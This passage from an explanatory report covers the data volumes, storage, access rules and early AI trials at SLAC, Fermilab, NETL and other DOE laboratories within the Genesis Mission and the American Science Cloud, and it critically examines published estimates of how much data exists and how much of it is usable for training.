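*The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022) estimates that experiments too large to handle at SLAC run for roughly 5% of the year. The tenfold reduction is the average expected by Thayer, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Massive Scale Data Analytics at LCLS-II*. The 160-petabyte figure excludes all the smaller experiments and is based on cameras that SLAC is still building. Even so, the zettabyte figure is about 8,000 times as large.

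### What LCLS keeps

For 2023, Thayer and colleagues give a rate of 200 gigabytes a second from the detectors and 20 gigabytes a second after reduction. Slides by Thayer (2023) report that the system had already taken in 200 gigabytes a second, at a million readings a second, with reduction switched on. From 2029, Thayer and colleagues expect more than 1,000 gigabytes a second from the detectors, which is still a design target, and more than 100 after reduction.

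The data pass through these stages:

1. Each detector labels its reading with the time and the number of the pulse, so that software can later combine everything recorded from that pulse.
2. Processors near the experiment correct the signal, for example by subtracting what each pixel reads in the dark.
3. Software reduces the data by a method that suits the experiment. In crystallography it can reject images in which the pulse missed the crystal. In other experiments it may keep only the bright part of an image, add up groups of pixels or compress the file.
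4. A share of the data, which the users choose, skips the reduction so that they can check its effect on their results.
5. The output goes to fast flash storage, where the team can work on it for one to five shifts of 12 hours.
6. The files move to disk, at SLAC or at an outside supercomputing centre, and stay there for four months after the experiment. A tape copy lasts ten years, and NERSC holds a second one.

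At 20 gigabytes a second, a 12-hour shift fills 864 terabytes, close to the forecast by Thayer and colleagues of about a petabyte a shift. Entire datasets from the older accelerator are only 1 to 50 terabytes.

A single graphics processor can do a good part of this work. Herbst's *ML4FE Technology Intro* describes an application in which one takes in 50 gigabytes a second and puts out five.

Rejecting an image is permanent, whereas some kinds of compression are fully reversible. *HeteroViT* (Dave, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that archiving everything would cost billions of dollars a year. It proposes spreading a very small AI model across the chips already between the camera and the computers to select which images to keep. In a software test, the model sorted images from an older camera into hits, misses and "maybes" with 85.5% accuracy. A larger network had scored 91%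 on similar images.

Dave and colleagues have not built the hardware, and they still need to measure how often the model would discard a good image. Losing a few good images may do little harm in crystallography, where thousands of others show the same molecule, but in a search for rare events those few could be all the useful data.

Crystallographers disagree about how much data loss to accept. According to Sauter and Mittan-Moreau, some would rather collect data more slowly and lose nothing. Sauter and Mittan-Moreau suspect that a much larger dataset would give a clearer result even with some loss, because the signal improves as images accumulate. But they also say that scientists always reprocess their data later with better settings, which requires the stored images. AI developers have the same problem, since a model trained on the LCLS archive can learn only from the data that remains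 after reduction.

### Rubin's images and alerts

The Rubin Observatory photographs the southern sky every three to four days with a 3.2-billion-pixel camera. Its ten-year survey, the Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST), was under way by October 2026, according to *The LSST Science Pipelines Software* (2026).

*The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Prompt Processing System* (Findeisen, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the camera produces 8 gigabytes every 39 seconds and 10 terabytes a night. If the telescope observes on 300 nights a year, it will produce 30 petabytes in ten years. This matches SLAC's total, so SLAC's figure almost certainly counts only raw images.

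Earlier estimates were higher. *The LSST Data Management System* (2015) gives an estimate of 15 terabytes a night. *Overview of the distributed image processing infrastructure to produce the Legacy Survey* (2023) puts the raw images at five petabytes a year, or 50 over the whole survey. *Integrating the PanDA Workload Management System with the Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (2023) has the highest figures, at more than 20 terabytes a night and about 60 petabytes over the survey. Its nightly figure includes calibration data, which astronomers use to correct for flaws in the camera, and this probably explains part of the difference.

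Processed data take up far more space than raw images. The observatory plans to use its latest software each year to reprocess every image taken since the survey began. Each release will contain corrected images, deeper images made by stacking many exposures, and a catalogue of the objects in them. The 2023 overview puts the output at 2.3 times the size of the input, on average. With 50 petabytes of raw images, the final release would be 115 petabytes, and ten yearly releases together would be about 630 petabytes. That total may explain why the other 2023 estimate for processed images is several hundred petabytes. Using SLAC's figure of 30 petabytes of raw images instead, the final release would be about 70 petabytes.

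Rubin's software also compares each new image with earlier ones of the same patch of sky and issues an alert for anything that has appeared, moved or changed in brightness. SLAC expects about 7 million alerts a night, and Findeisen and colleagues expect up to 10 million. The two figures are compatible because the system must handle the busiest nights as well as typical ones.

Astronomers depend on outside services called brokers to filter and classify the alerts. The *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026) reports that existing systems such as Kowalski reach their limit at roughly one million alerts a night from a single survey. Brokers need speed as well as capacity, because some of the most interesting events fade quickly and other telescopes have to observe them before they do.

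### Who can see the data, and when

Rubin's alerts come out within 60 to 120 seconds of the camera's shutter closing. The first ones went out on 24 February 2026.

The images take longer to reach astronomers. They travel from Chile through an encrypted connection to an "embargo" store at SLAC, which holds them before wider release. The store has 1.8 pebibytes of usable space, according to *USDF Infrastructure* (Veraldi, 2026). That is about two petabytes, enough for 200 nights at 10 terabytes a night, though its capacity does not show how long the observatory holds back any one image.

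Scientists get the full data releases through access centres in the United States and Chile and independent centres in other countries, according to *Data Movement Model for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (2025). By October 2026 the observatory had issued two previews. The first contained data from a small camera used in the telescope's test phase, and the second contained data from the full camera.

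LCLS serves about 1,000 users a year in roughly 100 experiments, and each team logs in to analyse its own data. The commitment to keep the files on tape for ten years does not include publishing them. Teams can also use the data outside SLAC. *The LCLStream Ecosystem for Multi-Institutional Dataset Exploration* (2025) describes a system that streams LCLS data to programs for AI training and other uses.

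SLAC's other X-ray source, the Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource (SSRL), keeps much less data. Under SSRL's *User Data Policy*, staff try to keep data for six months after an experiment but do not guarantee it, and users must copy their files before they leave. Anyone who wants to build a training set from old SSRL experiments may have to ask the original teams for the data.

### The Shared Science Data Facility

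SLAC stores and analyses most of these data at its Shared Science Data Facility (S3DF). S3DF serves LCLS, Rubin's US Data Facility and more than 25 other experiments, according to SLAC's *Scientific Computing Systems* page.

The main disk system can hold 90 pebibytes (about 101 petabytes), and Quijano shows 54 pebibytes (61 petabytes) in use. S3DF also has several petabytes of faster flash storage, and tape for archives. If LCLS eventually keeps 160 petabytes a year, even empty disks could not hold a year's output, so the move to tape after four months will be essential.

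S3DF has less computing power than the Genesis supercomputers. A user guide from KIPAC, an astrophysics institute at Stanford and SLAC, lists 370 GPUs and about 400 nodes without GPUs. Lux, at Oak Ridge, has more than ten times as many GPUs. Thayer and colleagues expect S3DF to be enough for about 80% of LCLS experiments and the rest to need a larger centre such as NERSC.

The network inside S3DF also depends on the data reduction at LCLS. The link between its two computer halls carries up to 1.6 terabits, or 200 gigabytes, a second. A raw stream of one terabyte a second would need five times that capacity, while the reduced stream of 100 gigabytes a second would use half of it. In February 2026 traffic peaked at about 900 gigabits a second, already more than half the link's capacity.

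S3DF is one of AmSC's infrastructure partners. For its 2026 conference, ESnet listed a demonstration of SLAC's version of the IRI API, which S3DF staff were building. One LCLS workflow could already run at either NERSC or S3DF through this interface. According to ORNL, LCLS and SSRL belong to a separate AmSC partnership of user facilities.

### S3AI, a test bed for fast AI

At a million pulses a second, 60,000 pulses would arrive in the 60 milliseconds that a signal needs to cross the United States and return. The AI that selects which data to keep must therefore run close to the detector, however good the connection to Oak Ridge or Argonne is.

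SLAC tests such systems in its Sandbox for Streaming AI (S3AI), a dedicated rack of servers attached to S3DF. Teams from laboratories, universities and companies can try a trained model on different kinds of chips and measure how quickly it handles a continuous stream of data. SLAC's *S3AI* page lists Nvidia and the fusion company Commonwealth Fusion Systems among the partners.

In one test, a model that reconstructs the shape of LCLS pulses produced a result every 10 microseconds, or 100,000 a second. SLAC sent the readings in turn to a group of Graphcore processors that worked at the same time, so each result may have taken longer than 10 microseconds. In a second test, a single chip from Groq (now Nvidia) took 10 microseconds to calculate the shape of the plasma in a fusion experiment. The second test is stricter for anyone who wants to control an experiment, because the answer has to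 arrive before the plasma changes.

Producing 100,000 results a second would just keep up with the 93,000 pulses a second that LCLS demonstrated in 2025, but it is a tenth of LCLS's design rate. SLAC was also still building the parts of the sandbox needed for an automated service, along with simple examples to help new users get started.

### Turning the data into training sets

SLAC takes part in more than ten Genesis projects, including SYNAPS-I on imaging, ISAAC on catalysts and MOAT on accelerators. Three others mainly prepare existing data for AI.

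**AI Universe**, which SLAC co-leads, is to combine data from Rubin, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) and other cosmology experiments so that astrophysicists can train large models on them. Rubin's images should show about 20 billion galaxies but give only a rough distance to each. DESI records the spectrum of a galaxy's light, which gives a much more precise distance, but it covers far fewer galaxies. A model trained on galaxies that appear in both surveys could estimate distances for the rest. It would be least reliable for the faintest galaxies, because DESI has few examples of them.

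**LAMBDA** (Lakehouse-Enabled AI Ready Multi-Modal Bioimaging Data Architecture) is meant to unify separate collections of data from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Biologists at DOE facilities examine these molecules with X-rays, neutrons or electrons, and each method shows something different.

Electron microscopy centres at SLAC funded by the National Institutes of Health collected 1.7 petabytes of raw images between June 2024 and April 2025. For X-ray data, missing descriptions of the images may be a bigger obstacle than volume. Sauter and Mittan-Moreau warn that neither the facility nor the software necessarily records which images belong to which sample and conditions. Without that record, LAMBDA could not match an X-ray image to an electron image of the same protein.

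**Knowledge Extraction** will use AI agents to recover data and documents from old experiments so that scientists can analyse them again. For example, an agent might use a scanned logbook to find the detector settings needed to interpret a set of files. Agents cannot recover files that no longer exist, and LCLS's ten-year retention period has already expired for data recorded before December 2016, although SLAC may have kept some of those data longer.

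The June article describes the aims of all three projects but reports no finished training sets and gives no sizes for them.

### What SLAC has put in the shared catalogue

SLAC's clearest known contribution to the AmSC Data Catalog comes from MAIQMag, a project on quantum magnets. S3DF staff helped extend Tiled, an open-source data-access program, so it can send dataset descriptions to the catalog automatically. According to ESnet's conference listing, MAIQMag was using this feature to find material for AI training. The listing also describes a workflow for three-dimensional X-ray images that connects to the catalog and is shared by SSRL and two other light sources.

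Neither example shows how many SLAC datasets the catalogue contains, and there is no public evidence that it includes the LCLS archive or Rubin's data releases.

According to Childers, only people at DOE laboratories could log in to AmSC in May 2026. University astronomers with access to Rubin's data therefore still had to use the observatory's own centres to get it.

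## Data held by the other laboratories

Laboratories other than SLAC hold data on subjects as different as particle collisions, fusion plasmas and oil wells. Most of the main collections belong to AmSC's infrastructure partners. But a laboratory's datasets are not automatically added to the shared Data Catalog when it becomes a partner, and few partners have shown publicly which of their datasets are in it.

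### Fermilab's platform for shared data

Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, runs the Fermi Data Platform (FDP), a store of curated datasets for Genesis teams. According to Fermilab, the platform uses thousands of hard drives with petabytes of space. In June 2026 it supported:

- measured and simulated collisions from CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Europe;
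- data from Fermilab's short-baseline neutrino experiments;
- data for quantum research, microelectronics and theoretical physics.

Fermilab was also preparing for the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), which has yet to start.

"Petabytes" here means disk space, not an amount of curated data. This is a small part of what the laboratory can store, since Fermilab has a separate archive that can provide access to hundreds of petabytes, according to its *Active Archive Facility* page. *Open Data and AI* (2026) explains that the LHC experiments will preserve their raw collider data but will not publish them at large scale, because there is too much and it is too hard to document. They instead publish simplified files for analysis and datasets made for particular uses.

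In February 2026 FDP held only public datasets. According to Norberg's *Fermi Data Platform* (2026), by April it had separate public and private areas with the following access rules.

| Task | What a researcher needed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Read public files through a web link or XRootD, a particle physics transfer protocol | No login |
| Copy public files with Globus | A Fermilab account, or permission from FDP staff |
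| Search the catalogue's website | A Fermilab account and membership of Fermilab's AmSC group |
| Read private files, or add any files | The same, plus a role in the relevant project |

An outsider could therefore download a public file but not search the catalogue that describes it. People also needed some connection to the Genesis Mission to get a Fermilab account for FDP. Fermilab plans to accept a central AmSC access token once AmSC provides one.

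In Norberg's sample transfer, a 2.5-gigabyte file took about 23 seconds to arrive at 107 megabytes a second. A petabyte would take 108 days at that speed. The transfer used a single connection, but Fermilab's link to ESnet can carry several terabits a second, enough for more than a thousand such transfers at once. A team that wanted a whole collection would have to run many transfers in parallel.

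Researchers can also leave the files at Fermilab and stream them. A program running at NERSC requests the parts of a file it needs and processes them as they arrive. The FDP team had done this with Parquet files, a format AmSC's lakehouse also uses. It had prototype code for HDF5, a common scientific format for large arrays, but its first users had not tested it.

FDP's catalogue uses MetaCat, a program from Fermilab. Norberg reported in February that the team was still comparing it with OpenMetadata, the software behind AmSC's catalogue. Fermilab's *Collaborative project opportunities in the Genesis Mission* describes FDP's metadata as "synchronized" with AmSC's. That page probably describes an early plan, because it also lists Globus transfers as "coming soon", and FDP had them by February. Norberg's April slides include a demonstration of data that FDP had pushed to AmSC's catalogue, but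 list automatic synchronisation as unfinished.

### Turning collisions into tokens

FDP's first main user was TREASURE, a project that prepares collider data for AI. Brookhaven leads it, with Argonne, Berkeley Lab, Fermilab and SLAC. *Hunting for TREASURE in HEP collider data*, the proposal by Cavaliere, Hopkins and colleagues, identifies the main obstacle as exabytes of data in incompatible formats. Each experiment has its own detector and software, so a program that reads CMS files usually cannot read files from ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector at the LHC.

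Cavaliere, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *HEP Pilot*, describe the process:

1. Software extracts the reconstructed objects from an experiment's own files. These include electrons, muons and jets, which are sprays of particles that come from a single quark or gluon.
2. It writes the objects as tables in a common format. Index numbers connect each particle to its jet and each jet to its collision.
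3. A tokenizer turns each object's measurements into whole numbers. It has a "codebook", a numbered list of typical patterns that it learned from the data, and it records the number of the closest entry.
4. A transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, trains on the resulting sequences.

The third step discards detail, which the proposal names as the project's main technical risk. The team has tested this step on a public ATLAS simulation of 200 million jets. With a large codebook, the tokens reproduced the jets to within 1%. A model that identifies what kind of quark started a jet did almost as well on tokens as on the original measurements. Results were worse when a model had to pick out Higgs boson decays using whole collisions. Cavaliere and colleagues call that result "not very good" and note that they used a very small training set. TREASURE also plans to release the data without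 tokens, so physicists who need the lost detail can still get it.

A trial with ATLAS data exposed deficiencies in the new common format, according to *Open Data Activities* (Stanislaus, 2026). The team then asked for 10 million simulated ATLAS collisions in that format. In April it had not decided where to keep the standardized files, and its options included FDP, CERN's public data portal and commercial clouds. By May it was working with FDP to host a tokenized dataset.

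TREASURE scheduled its first tokenized release of public LHC data for the 2026 financial year, which ended on 30 September. Raw detector signals, data from Fermilab's closed Tevatron collider and data from Japan's Belle II experiment are due the following year. TREASURE's first datasets are far smaller than the exabytes of data in the proposal, which are the problem it is meant to address.

### The Energy Data eXchange

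The National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) works on fossil fuels, geothermal energy and critical minerals. Its Energy Data eXchange (EDX) is both a library of published data and a set of private workspaces. Project teams keep their files in a workspace during research and publish them when ready. NETL's *Energy Data Exchange* entry in the federal data catalogue gives the access level as "restricted public".

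Much of EDX concerns what is underground. It has data on oil and gas, geothermal heat, rare-earth elements and places to store carbon dioxide, as well as on pipelines and power lines. The files include databases, maps, models, reports and digital notebooks. NETL has built several ways into the collection:

- **EDX Spatial** has more than 1,000 map layers, which users can query without specialist software. NETL's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Energy Applications* (2026) lists a chatbot for making maps as "upcoming".
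- **EDX Discover** brings together thousands of items from over three decades of underground research, from EDX and other sources.
- **ClaiMM** covers critical minerals, from deposits and waste materials through processing to supply chains. NETL plans to let users run models inside it and to add AI recommendations of suitable data and tools.

EDX is a good place to look for the data on rare earths in coal ash that the agent in the earlier example needed. It has supplementary data for a NETL method of assessing where rare earths occur in coal and other sedimentary rocks. Data about a coal deposit do not give the composition of a particular power plant's ash, though, so a researcher would still have to find or make those measurements.

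The collection is small by the standards of particle physics. Mining Connection reported, in 2021 or later, that EDX provided access to more than 370 terabytes and had 3,600 registered users and 1,200 workspaces. NETL has reported over 15 terabytes of curated public data. These figures suggest that about 4% of the data was public, though they may come from different years.

Small collections can still be hard to prepare. A few terabytes of well records, maps and reports from hundreds of projects need hundreds of descriptions, while a single description can cover a petabyte of detector data in one format. Terms of use can also be missing. The entry for NETL's *EDX Discover* itself gives its licence as "License Not Specified". Anyone who wanted to publish a model trained on EDX data would have to check each dataset's terms.

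ORNL listed EDX among AmSC's partners in January 2026. EDX's founder, Kelly Rose, now leads data research and development for the Genesis Mission, according to ORNL's *Kelly Rose PhD*. These links are strong, but they do not show how many EDX datasets AmSC has registered.

### The remaining collections

| Source | Contents | Size and form | Who can use it | Link to AmSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlueX, Jefferson Lab | Particles from collisions between photons and protons | Petabytes; raw files and event tables | Mainly the experiment's own members | One of the first planned uses, through HAIDIS |
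| Light and neutron sources at Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven and Oak Ridge | X-ray and neutron images and scattering patterns | Many petabytes; images and arrays | Mainly the teams that took the data | Joint demonstration with SLAC; extent of registration unclear |
| OpenCosmo, Argonne | Simulated universes and galaxies | Petabytes; HDF5 files | Staff of DOE laboratories and users of two computing centres | Uses some AmSC software; registration unclear |
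| DIII-D, General Atomics | Sensor readings and images of fusion plasmas | Terabytes in one AI team's collection; time series, spectrograms and images | Mainly the experiment's research teams | One of the first planned uses, for a digital twin |
| Stellar-AI, Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory | Fusion simulations and data for a digital twin of the NSTX-U experiment | Unclear | Unclear | Partner that supplies mostly software |
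| DeepLynx, Idaho | Linked engineering data, including data from reactor projects | Unclear | Depends on the project | Partner; registration unclear |

The American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A* says that data providers will keep control over access, so registering a collection would not necessarily open it to new users.

**Nuclear physics.** Lersch says large experiments such as GlueX and sPHENIX, a detector at Brookhaven, produce on the order of 100 petabytes of data a year, but does not give separate figures for the two. HAIDIS, Jefferson Lab's project for AmSC, uses GlueX data to solve "inverse problems", working backwards from what a detector recorded to the physics that caused it. Its first test uses a standard chart of how energy divides among three particles when a heavier one decays. Lersch calls the first results promising but says the team is still tuning the system.

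In another project, five laboratories will prepare curated nuclear datasets through AmSC's Data Providers Program. According to DOE's *Advances In AI for Science* (2026), they will release a realistic simulation of the future Electron-Ion Collider and measurements from an older Jefferson Lab experiment. Dunlop's *Treasure* (2026) gives a schedule of quarterly releases that begin with simulated data and move on to real data. Simulations are a convenient start because the correct answer for every collision is known.

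**X-rays and neutrons.** Lee reports that Berkeley's Advanced Light Source leads SYNAPS-I, which brings together experts from DOE's light and neutron sources. The data include three-dimensional images of microchips and videos of metal parts being 3D printed. AmSC's separate demonstration covers six facilities at Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC. At Berkeley, one aim is to analyse images fast enough for scientists to see how an experiment is going while it runs.

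**Simulated universes.** The largest simulation on the OpenCosmo portal follows two trillion particles of matter under gravity. If each particle's position, velocity and identifier take up 32 bytes, one snapshot is 64 terabytes. Most researchers need much less. In an example in *OpenCosmo*, a user asks for every clump of matter above a certain mass. About five minutes later, the portal returns 17 million of them in a 2.6-gigabyte file, roughly 25,000 times smaller than the snapshot.

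The portal also has a simulation with 1.2 trillion particles, a catalogue of artificial galaxies and 64 smaller simulations that include gas. A four-trillion-particle simulation with gas, the largest of its kind, is to follow. Researchers without an account at a computing centre can use an older portal, but it offers only ready-made files. *OpenCosmo* slides from March describe it as impractical for terabytes of data. *Investigating The Effects of Early Dark Energy on Large-scale Structure* (2026) released its simulations through both portals.

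**Fusion.** In each run, called a shot, DIII-D heats a gas until it becomes a plasma and holds it in a magnetic field for a few seconds. *Towards Large-Scale Heterogeneous Data Organization for Scientific Foundation Models* (Chen, Bouchiat and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 kinds of measurement that an AI model could use. The fastest sensors take readings about 50,000 times as often as the slowest. Some sensors fail or run only part of the time, and some plasma-control equipment can disable nearby sensors.

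Chen and colleagues give the sampling rates as 0.04 to 2,000 hertz, but they almost certainly mean kilohertz. A sensor sampling at 0.04 hertz would take one reading every 25 seconds, and an average shot lasts five seconds. Sensors sampling at 2,000 hertz could not detect the waves of 100 to 250 kilohertz that the paper discusses. A physicist would notice the error immediately, but a program that took the units literally would get every time interval wrong by a factor of 1,000.

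### Testing the estimates of the total

ORNL's rough estimates of "exabytes" of data and "multiple petabytes" of curated data include X-ray sources and colliders but exclude EDX and the fusion experiments.

The most detailed outside estimate comes from Alan Thompson, an independent AI analyst. His *A Comprehensive Analysis of US Science Datasets* (2026) lists 30 datasets that Genesis seems likely to use and estimates their total size at about 3,636 petabytes, or 3.6 exabytes. Thompson calls the figures rough, and more than two-thirds of the total comes from entries with serious problems.

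| Part of Thompson's estimate | Petabytes | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear stockpile data | 1,000 | Classified, and the supporting text gives no size |
| Input and output logs of two Oak Ridge supercomputers | 700 | Suspiciously close to the capacity of the laboratory's disk system |
| Argonne's upgraded X-ray source, LCLS-II, Rubin and DUNE | 890 | Largely data that these instruments have yet to collect |
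| The other 26 minus two entries (24 datasets) | 1,046 | Varies |

The remaining 24 datasets total about one exabyte, and some of those entries are doubtful too. Thompson lists 16 petabytes for EDX, 43 times the figure in Mining Connection. The 100 petabytes listed for cosmology is the amount one pair of simulations generated, and much less may have been kept. Thompson lists only 10 petabytes in total for Jefferson Lab's accelerator, which is probably too low.

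In December 2025, *Genesis Mission datasets* (Thompson, 2025) included a projected five petabytes from a reactor in Idaho. The January version replaced that entry with five petabytes of "stealth/non-public/top secret" data, for which it gave no source, so the total stayed the same.

An estimate that the laboratories store an exabyte or more of data is still plausible, because Fermilab's archive alone can handle hundreds of petabytes. The amount that a Genesis team could find, get permission to use and train a model on is far smaller.

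### Why detector data are not like text

Thompson converts the total to text tokens at 250 trillion per petabyte, or four bytes per token, which is about right for English. This gives 909 quadrillion tokens, about 25,000 times the 36 trillion in the training set of Qwen 3, a language model from China. Thompson acknowledges that scientific data do not tokenize like English and uses the conversion to keep the figures simple. The comparison is still misleading, because a byte of detector data and a byte of text can contain very different amounts of information.

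The number of tokens in TREASURE's jet data depends heavily on the tokenizer. The ATLAS simulation has 20 measurements for each particle track. At four bytes each, they take up 80 bytes, or 20 tokens by Thompson's rule. The project's sample code uses three tokens per particle, each chosen from a codebook of 512 entries. Together these take up 27 bits, less than a twentieth of the original 640. The raw detector signals for the same particle would take up even more space than the 20 measurements.

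The number of bytes also depends on how engineers set up an instrument. If they double the sampling rate of a sensor that measures a slowly changing temperature, the file doubles in size but contains almost no new information about the temperature. In Chen and colleagues' fusion data, spectrograms, which show how the strength of each frequency changes over time, make up 87% of the values but come from only five of the 23 kinds of measurement. The plasma current takes up very little space, but a model without it would lack one of the most important facts about the shot.

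Random noise is an extreme case. Compression software shortens a file by finding patterns in it, and noise has none, so a file of noise stays large. A model can learn how noisy the detector is from a small sample, and it learns nothing about nature from petabytes more.

Repeated measurements are useful, but each one adds less than the last. Physicists record billions of similar collisions because rare processes and small effects show up only in large samples. Recording four times as many collisions typically halves the statistical uncertainty of a measurement. Another million ordinary collisions mostly refine averages that physicists already know. Text contains repetition too, and developers remove many duplicate pages before training, but a new textbook can introduce a subject that no earlier page covered.

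A short simulation program and its starting conditions can generate a 64-terabyte snapshot. The snapshot is valuable because it took a supercomputer to produce. A model can learn from it how matter clusters, but cannot learn any physics that the programmers left out of the simulation.

Text can also be understood largely without outside documentation, whereas a detector file may lack even its units. Thompson argues that even 0.1% of the total, after filtering, would be about 1,000 trillion tokens. That holds only if the conversion is sound and someone has done the filtering, which is the slow and expensive part.

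For some uses, the token count may understate the data's value. A few gigabytes of measurements on a new alloy could be more useful to a materials scientist than any amount of web text, since nobody has recorded the results anywhere else. Counts suited to each science would be more informative, such as the number of fusion shots with working sensors, materials with measured properties, or collisions with known uncertainties.

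## What research teams have done with the platform

Most of the trials so far come from teams whose instruments produce data faster than people can analyse it. These teams sent measurements to supercomputers, some through early versions of AmSC's services, and many presented their work at ESnet's 2026 conference. The largest effort is SYNAPS-I, the imaging project that Berkeley Lab's Advanced Light Source (ALS) leads. Its members say AI has cut some analysis from months to minutes.

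### The images SYNAPS-I works on

SYNAPS-I covers seven X-ray and neutron facilities, according to Berkeley Lab's *How a machine learning pipeline could accelerate innovation* (2026). Meta (2026), which supplies two of the project's AI models, says the team has 60 researchers in five laboratories. Lee reports that the facilities have 17 tomography beamlines (stations where scientists put samples in the beam) between them. The project could extend to all 17, but the published trials involve only a few.

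In tomography, a sample turns in the beam while a camera takes a couple of thousand pictures, and software reconstructs a three-dimensional image from them. Ptychography shows finer detail. A narrow beam moves across the sample in overlapping spots, and software calculates an image from the pattern the X-rays make at each spot.

Both methods produce a greyscale image. To measure anything in it, a scientist must first label each part as a pore, a crack, a mineral grain and so on. This step, called segmentation, took up most of the months of work.

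### From detector to three-dimensional image

Abramov, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Advanced Light Source Science Through Multi-Facility HPC Workflows*, timed the steps before segmentation at the ALS's tomography beamline, 8.3.2. The data take two routes at once. On the fast route, camera images stream into the memory of a computer at NERSC, which reconstructs the volume on four GPUs and returns three slices through it as a preview. On the slower route, software saves the scan as a file, copies it to both NERSC and Argonne, and reconstructs it there using a method that gives a better image.

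| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Typical scan, 20–30 gigabytes | About 3 minutes |
| Fast route: reconstruct a 20-gigabyte scan | 7–8 seconds |
| Fast route: return the preview | Under 1 second |
| Slower route: move the file to the beamline's server and record its metadata | 56 seconds (median) |
| Slower route at NERSC: copy, reconstruct and return | 28 minutes (median) |
| Slower route at Argonne: copy, reconstruct and return | 19 minutes (median) |

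The medians come from 100 successful runs, so they exclude failures. They also exclude most of the usual wait for a supercomputer, because the team had priority at NERSC and an on-demand queue at Argonne. The last two rows combine copying and computing time. At 10 gigabits a second, 30 gigabytes take 24 seconds to copy, so computing and writing files probably account for most of the time in those rows.

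A busy team starts a new scan every three to five minutes, so the preview arrives in time for the team to change the next scan. The full image arrives several scans later.

Abramov and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 100 times. They base the comparison on the recollection of a scientist who has used the beamline for a decade and once waited 45 minutes to save a scan, then another hour for a single slice. That total of 105 minutes is 630 times as long as the 10-second preview, but only about four to five times as long as the slower route, which now delivers the whole volume rather than a single slice. Much of the old delay came from saving the file, before any analysis began.

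The reconstruction used no AI model, and the team built the system on Globus and the centres' existing interfaces, without AmSC.

### From months to minutes

Elavarthi, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Reconstruction to Interpretation* that a complete analysis of tomography data can take up to several months because of manual labelling, data handling and a shortage of computers. A team that heats or crushes a sample during the scan may find out that the experiment failed only weeks later, after its time at the beamline has ended.

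The clearest example of the faster method is a study of drought in grapevines. The team scanned vine stems at the ALS to see which of the tiny water-carrying vessels had dried out. Previously, an expert needed a month to label the vessels at each stage of the drought. The new pipeline reconstructs the image and labels it in about 15 minutes. It uses two of Meta's open models, which the team trained further on beamline images. DINOv3 recognises structures, and SAM 3 draws their outlines.

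A working month of 160 hours is 640 times as long as 15 minutes, so the gain is huge even if the month was a rough estimate. But the comparison is between a person and a large computer, since the team ran the models on 300 GPUs. If all 300 worked on one volume for the full 15 minutes, that volume took 75 GPU-hours, and 17 beamlines doing the same at once would need 5,100 GPUs. The 15 minutes also exclude the work of preparing the models. Meta, which has an interest in the result, gives no figure for how often the labels were right.

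Elavarthi and colleagues give accuracy figures for a smaller model that sorts an image into six general categories, such as pores and bright regions. They trained it on 20 labelled slices and tested it on five others, where it scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the human labels. However, each test slice came from the same scan as four of the training slices, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model works on new materials. The team also tried the model on other samples, but judged those results by eye.

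The model's advantage over the usual shortcut, which sorts pixels by brightness, was greatest for pores. On one slice of basalt it scored 0.845 for pores, against 0.182 for the shortcut. Elavarthi and colleagues describe the output as a first pass, good enough to show whether an experiment is working. A scientist who needs exact labels may still have to correct the model's labels by hand or train a specialised model.

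"Months to minutes" is therefore a fair description of the grapevine labelling, but still a goal for the project as a whole. Lee describes the change as already made, but Inder Monga, AmSC's deputy leader, told ESnet in July that SYNAPS-I "will compress" analysis from months to near real time. Johanna Nelson Weker of SSRL, SLAC's older X-ray source, also used the future tense in the June SLAC article that Stanford University republished. She expects users to leave the beamline with results ready for publication, which is much more than a first pass.

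### Live analysis of protein crystals

Pamela Schleissner, a researcher at SLAC's X-ray laser (LCLS), made a similar claim in the same article. She said work that used to take days or weeks can now happen in real time, while the experiment is running.

The trial closest to this description used data from MFX, an LCLS station for crystallography. The software looks for Bragg peaks, the bright spots in each crystal's X-ray pattern. ESnet lists the steps:

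1. The images go from LCLS to NERSC.
2. A job starts on the Perlmutter supercomputer, where LCLS software reads and cleans the images.
3. An AI model called PeakNet finds the peaks.
4. The job saves their positions in files, which go back to LCLS.

ESnet doesn't say how long any of these steps take or which AmSC services are involved. The team can use a live count of peaks to check whether its pulses are hitting good crystals, which is valuable during a short experiment. Other software must still work out how each crystal was turned, combine thousands of patterns and calculate the shape of the protein, which takes days or weeks.

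Live analysis of LCLS data at NERSC predates AmSC. Blaschke, Wittwer and colleagues described it in a 2023 paper that Abramov and colleagues cite. Because the laser's fast accelerator has been off since the end of 2025, no experiment in 2026 could test the new system at near a million pulses a second.

### A digital twin for the DIII-D fusion device

Scientists at DIII-D run a plasma shot every 10 to 20 minutes. Between shots, they try to understand the last one and choose settings for the next. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Using AI and supercomputers to streamline fusion experiments* describes two programs that help. CAKE combines readings from many sensors to calculate the plasma's magnetic state. IonOrb traces fast particles to find where they would hit the wall, so operators can protect it.

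A full CAKE run takes 30 to 60 minutes on a supercomputer, too long to finish between two shots. The DIII-D team is therefore training surrogates of such programs, which produce results almost instantly. These go into a digital twin of the device, where scientists can test settings without using a real shot.

At ESnet's conference, the team took data from an experimental shot, ran several virtual versions of it and compared the options. AmSC started jobs at NERSC and Argonne, tracked the training of the models and provided an interface for questions in plain English. Argonne and DIII-D have worked together for 25 years, since before AmSC, and Argonne's staff had set up on-demand queues and automated accounts for the experiment.

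The surrogate cuts the wait in the control room from an hour to almost nothing, but this doesn't count the many full CAKE and IonOrb runs that the team needs to train the models. The surrogate's results are also useful only if they are close to those of the full runs, and the team has yet to validate the twin on the working device. *Mixed-Fidelity, Multi-Model Optimization within the DIII-D Digital Twin* (Kostuk, 2026) lists continuously updating the models with experimental data among the main remaining challenges. No one has yet published a case of a shot that went better because of the twin.

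### Predicting when a plasma will become unstable

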